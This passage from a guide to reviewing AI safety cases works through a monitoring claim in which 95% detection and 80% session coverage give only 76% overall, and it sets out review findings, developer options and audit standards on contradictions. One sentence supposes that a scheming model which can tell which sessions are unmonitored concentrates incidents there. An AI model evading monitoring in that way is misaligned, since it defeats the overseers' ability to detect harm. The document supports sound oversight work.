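If incidents are spread evenly across sessions, s is 0.80, and if nobody detects incidents in unmonitored sessions, u is 0. Detection is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, and the model fails the criterion. The company would miss 240 out of 1,000 serious incidents, when its criterion allows 100.

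Uncertainty about the 95% figure isn't large enough to make the summary correct. With 190 detections in 200 trials, the true rate in monitored sessions is probably between about 91% and 97%, and even 97% would give an overall rate of only 78%.

The two assumptions matter more. If the company monitors its riskiest projects first, 96% of serious incidents might happen in monitored sessions, and detection would be about 91%, which is a pass. If a dishonest employee or a scheming model can tell which sessions are unmonitored, the incidents may be concentrated there. With half of them in unmonitored sessions, detection would fall to 47.5%. The reviewer should therefore avoid writing that detection "is" 76%. The finding might read:

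> Finding 3 is that the document does not show that monitoring meets the 90% criterion. Section 2 of version 1.2 (4 May) requires that monitoring "detect at least 90% of serious incidents during internal use", and the author confirmed in writing on 12 May that this applies to all sessions. Section 5 reports that the monitor "detected 95% of serious incidents in monitored sessions", but Section 8 states that it "covers 80% of sessions". The summary cites only Section 5. The test log confirms the detection rate, with 190 detections in 200 staged incidents, and the April session records confirm the coverage. The author knows of no other control that detects incidents in unmonitored sessions. If incidents are spread evenly and nobody detects the unmonitored ones, overall detection is 76%. To reach 90% at the present detection rate, about 95% of serious incidents would have to occur in monitored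 sessions. The document contains no evidence of this, and the author has no data on where incidents occur. The case for internal use depends on the 90% criterion, so the reviewer does not support approval of version 1.2. Until the developer resolves the finding, staff should use the model only in monitored sessions.

The restriction in the last sentence applies the stricter reading for now. It works only if the developer can block unmonitored sessions, which the reviewer should verify.

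The developer can respond in several ways:

- It can make the restriction permanent. The 95% result then covers every permitted session, and even the lower end of its range, 91%, meets the criterion. The claim becomes narrower and the evidence fits it.
- It can monitor more sessions. At 95% coverage, overall detection would be just over 90% on the same assumptions. But if the monitor's true rate is 91%, the figure is only 86%, so a careful reviewer would ask for wider coverage or a larger test.
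- It can add another control for the unmonitored sessions, such as a daily review of code changes. That control would have to catch 70% of the serious incidents there.
- It can collect evidence that nearly all serious incidents happen in monitored sessions. This will be difficult, because the company has the least information about the sessions it doesn't monitor.
- It can ask the risk owner to accept a lower detection rate. The document must then say that the model missed the original criterion, who accepted this and why.

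Improving the monitor alone can't solve the problem. Even a perfect monitor that covered 80% of sessions would detect only 80% of incidents if incidents were spread evenly across all sessions.

Section 8 undercuts the summary's argument, in the defeater literature's sense of the term, so repeating the 200 trials and getting 95% again would not repair the argument.

### Why not to choose the convenient reading

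The reviewer in this example could have avoided the discussion by deciding that "serious incidents" in the criterion meant those in monitored sessions. The criterion's author may even have meant that. But if the reviewer had adopted this reading without saying so, a director would see that the model passed without knowing that the result depended on an interpretation, or that the company could miss a quarter of its serious incidents.

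A reviewer who silently picks one reading also makes a decision that belongs to the risk owner, who has the authority to decide whether 76% is good enough. This is equally true when the reviewer picks the stricter reading and blocks a release, because the developer then can't challenge the interpretation or correct the text. The uncorrected passage also stays in the document, where whoever writes the next safety case may copy it.

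A contradiction also raises doubts about the rest of the document. If nobody compared Section 5 with Section 8, perhaps nobody compared the other sections either. ISA 500 requires auditors to consider how an inconsistency affects other parts of the audit, which they can do only if the first reviewer recorded the contradiction.

### When a contradiction is harmless

Many contradictions don't deserve a finding. If one section of the example gave the detection rate in monitored sessions as 95% and another as 94.6%, the difference would probably be rounding and would change nothing. Under ISA 720, the test is whether an error would influence the people who rely on the document, and not every error will. CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, explains that in financial audits an immaterial error doesn't affect the auditor's opinion. The reviewer can simply send the author a list of such slips.

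Even a small discrepancy can matter if it changes a conclusion. The difference between 90.2% and 89.8% decides whether a model passes a 90% criterion, while an equal difference between 95% and 94.6% does not. Small errors can also add up, which is why auditors following ISA 705 judge them both individually and in aggregate. Ten rounding errors that all favour the developer deserve more attention than ten with mixed effects.

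Some disagreements should stay in the document. ISA 720 accepts that management may have sufficient grounds for a valid difference of judgement. If the security team rates a risk "moderate" and the alignment team rates it "low" from the same evidence, making them agree on one rating would remove information the board could use. The document should give both ratings, the reasons for each, and which one the decision relies on.
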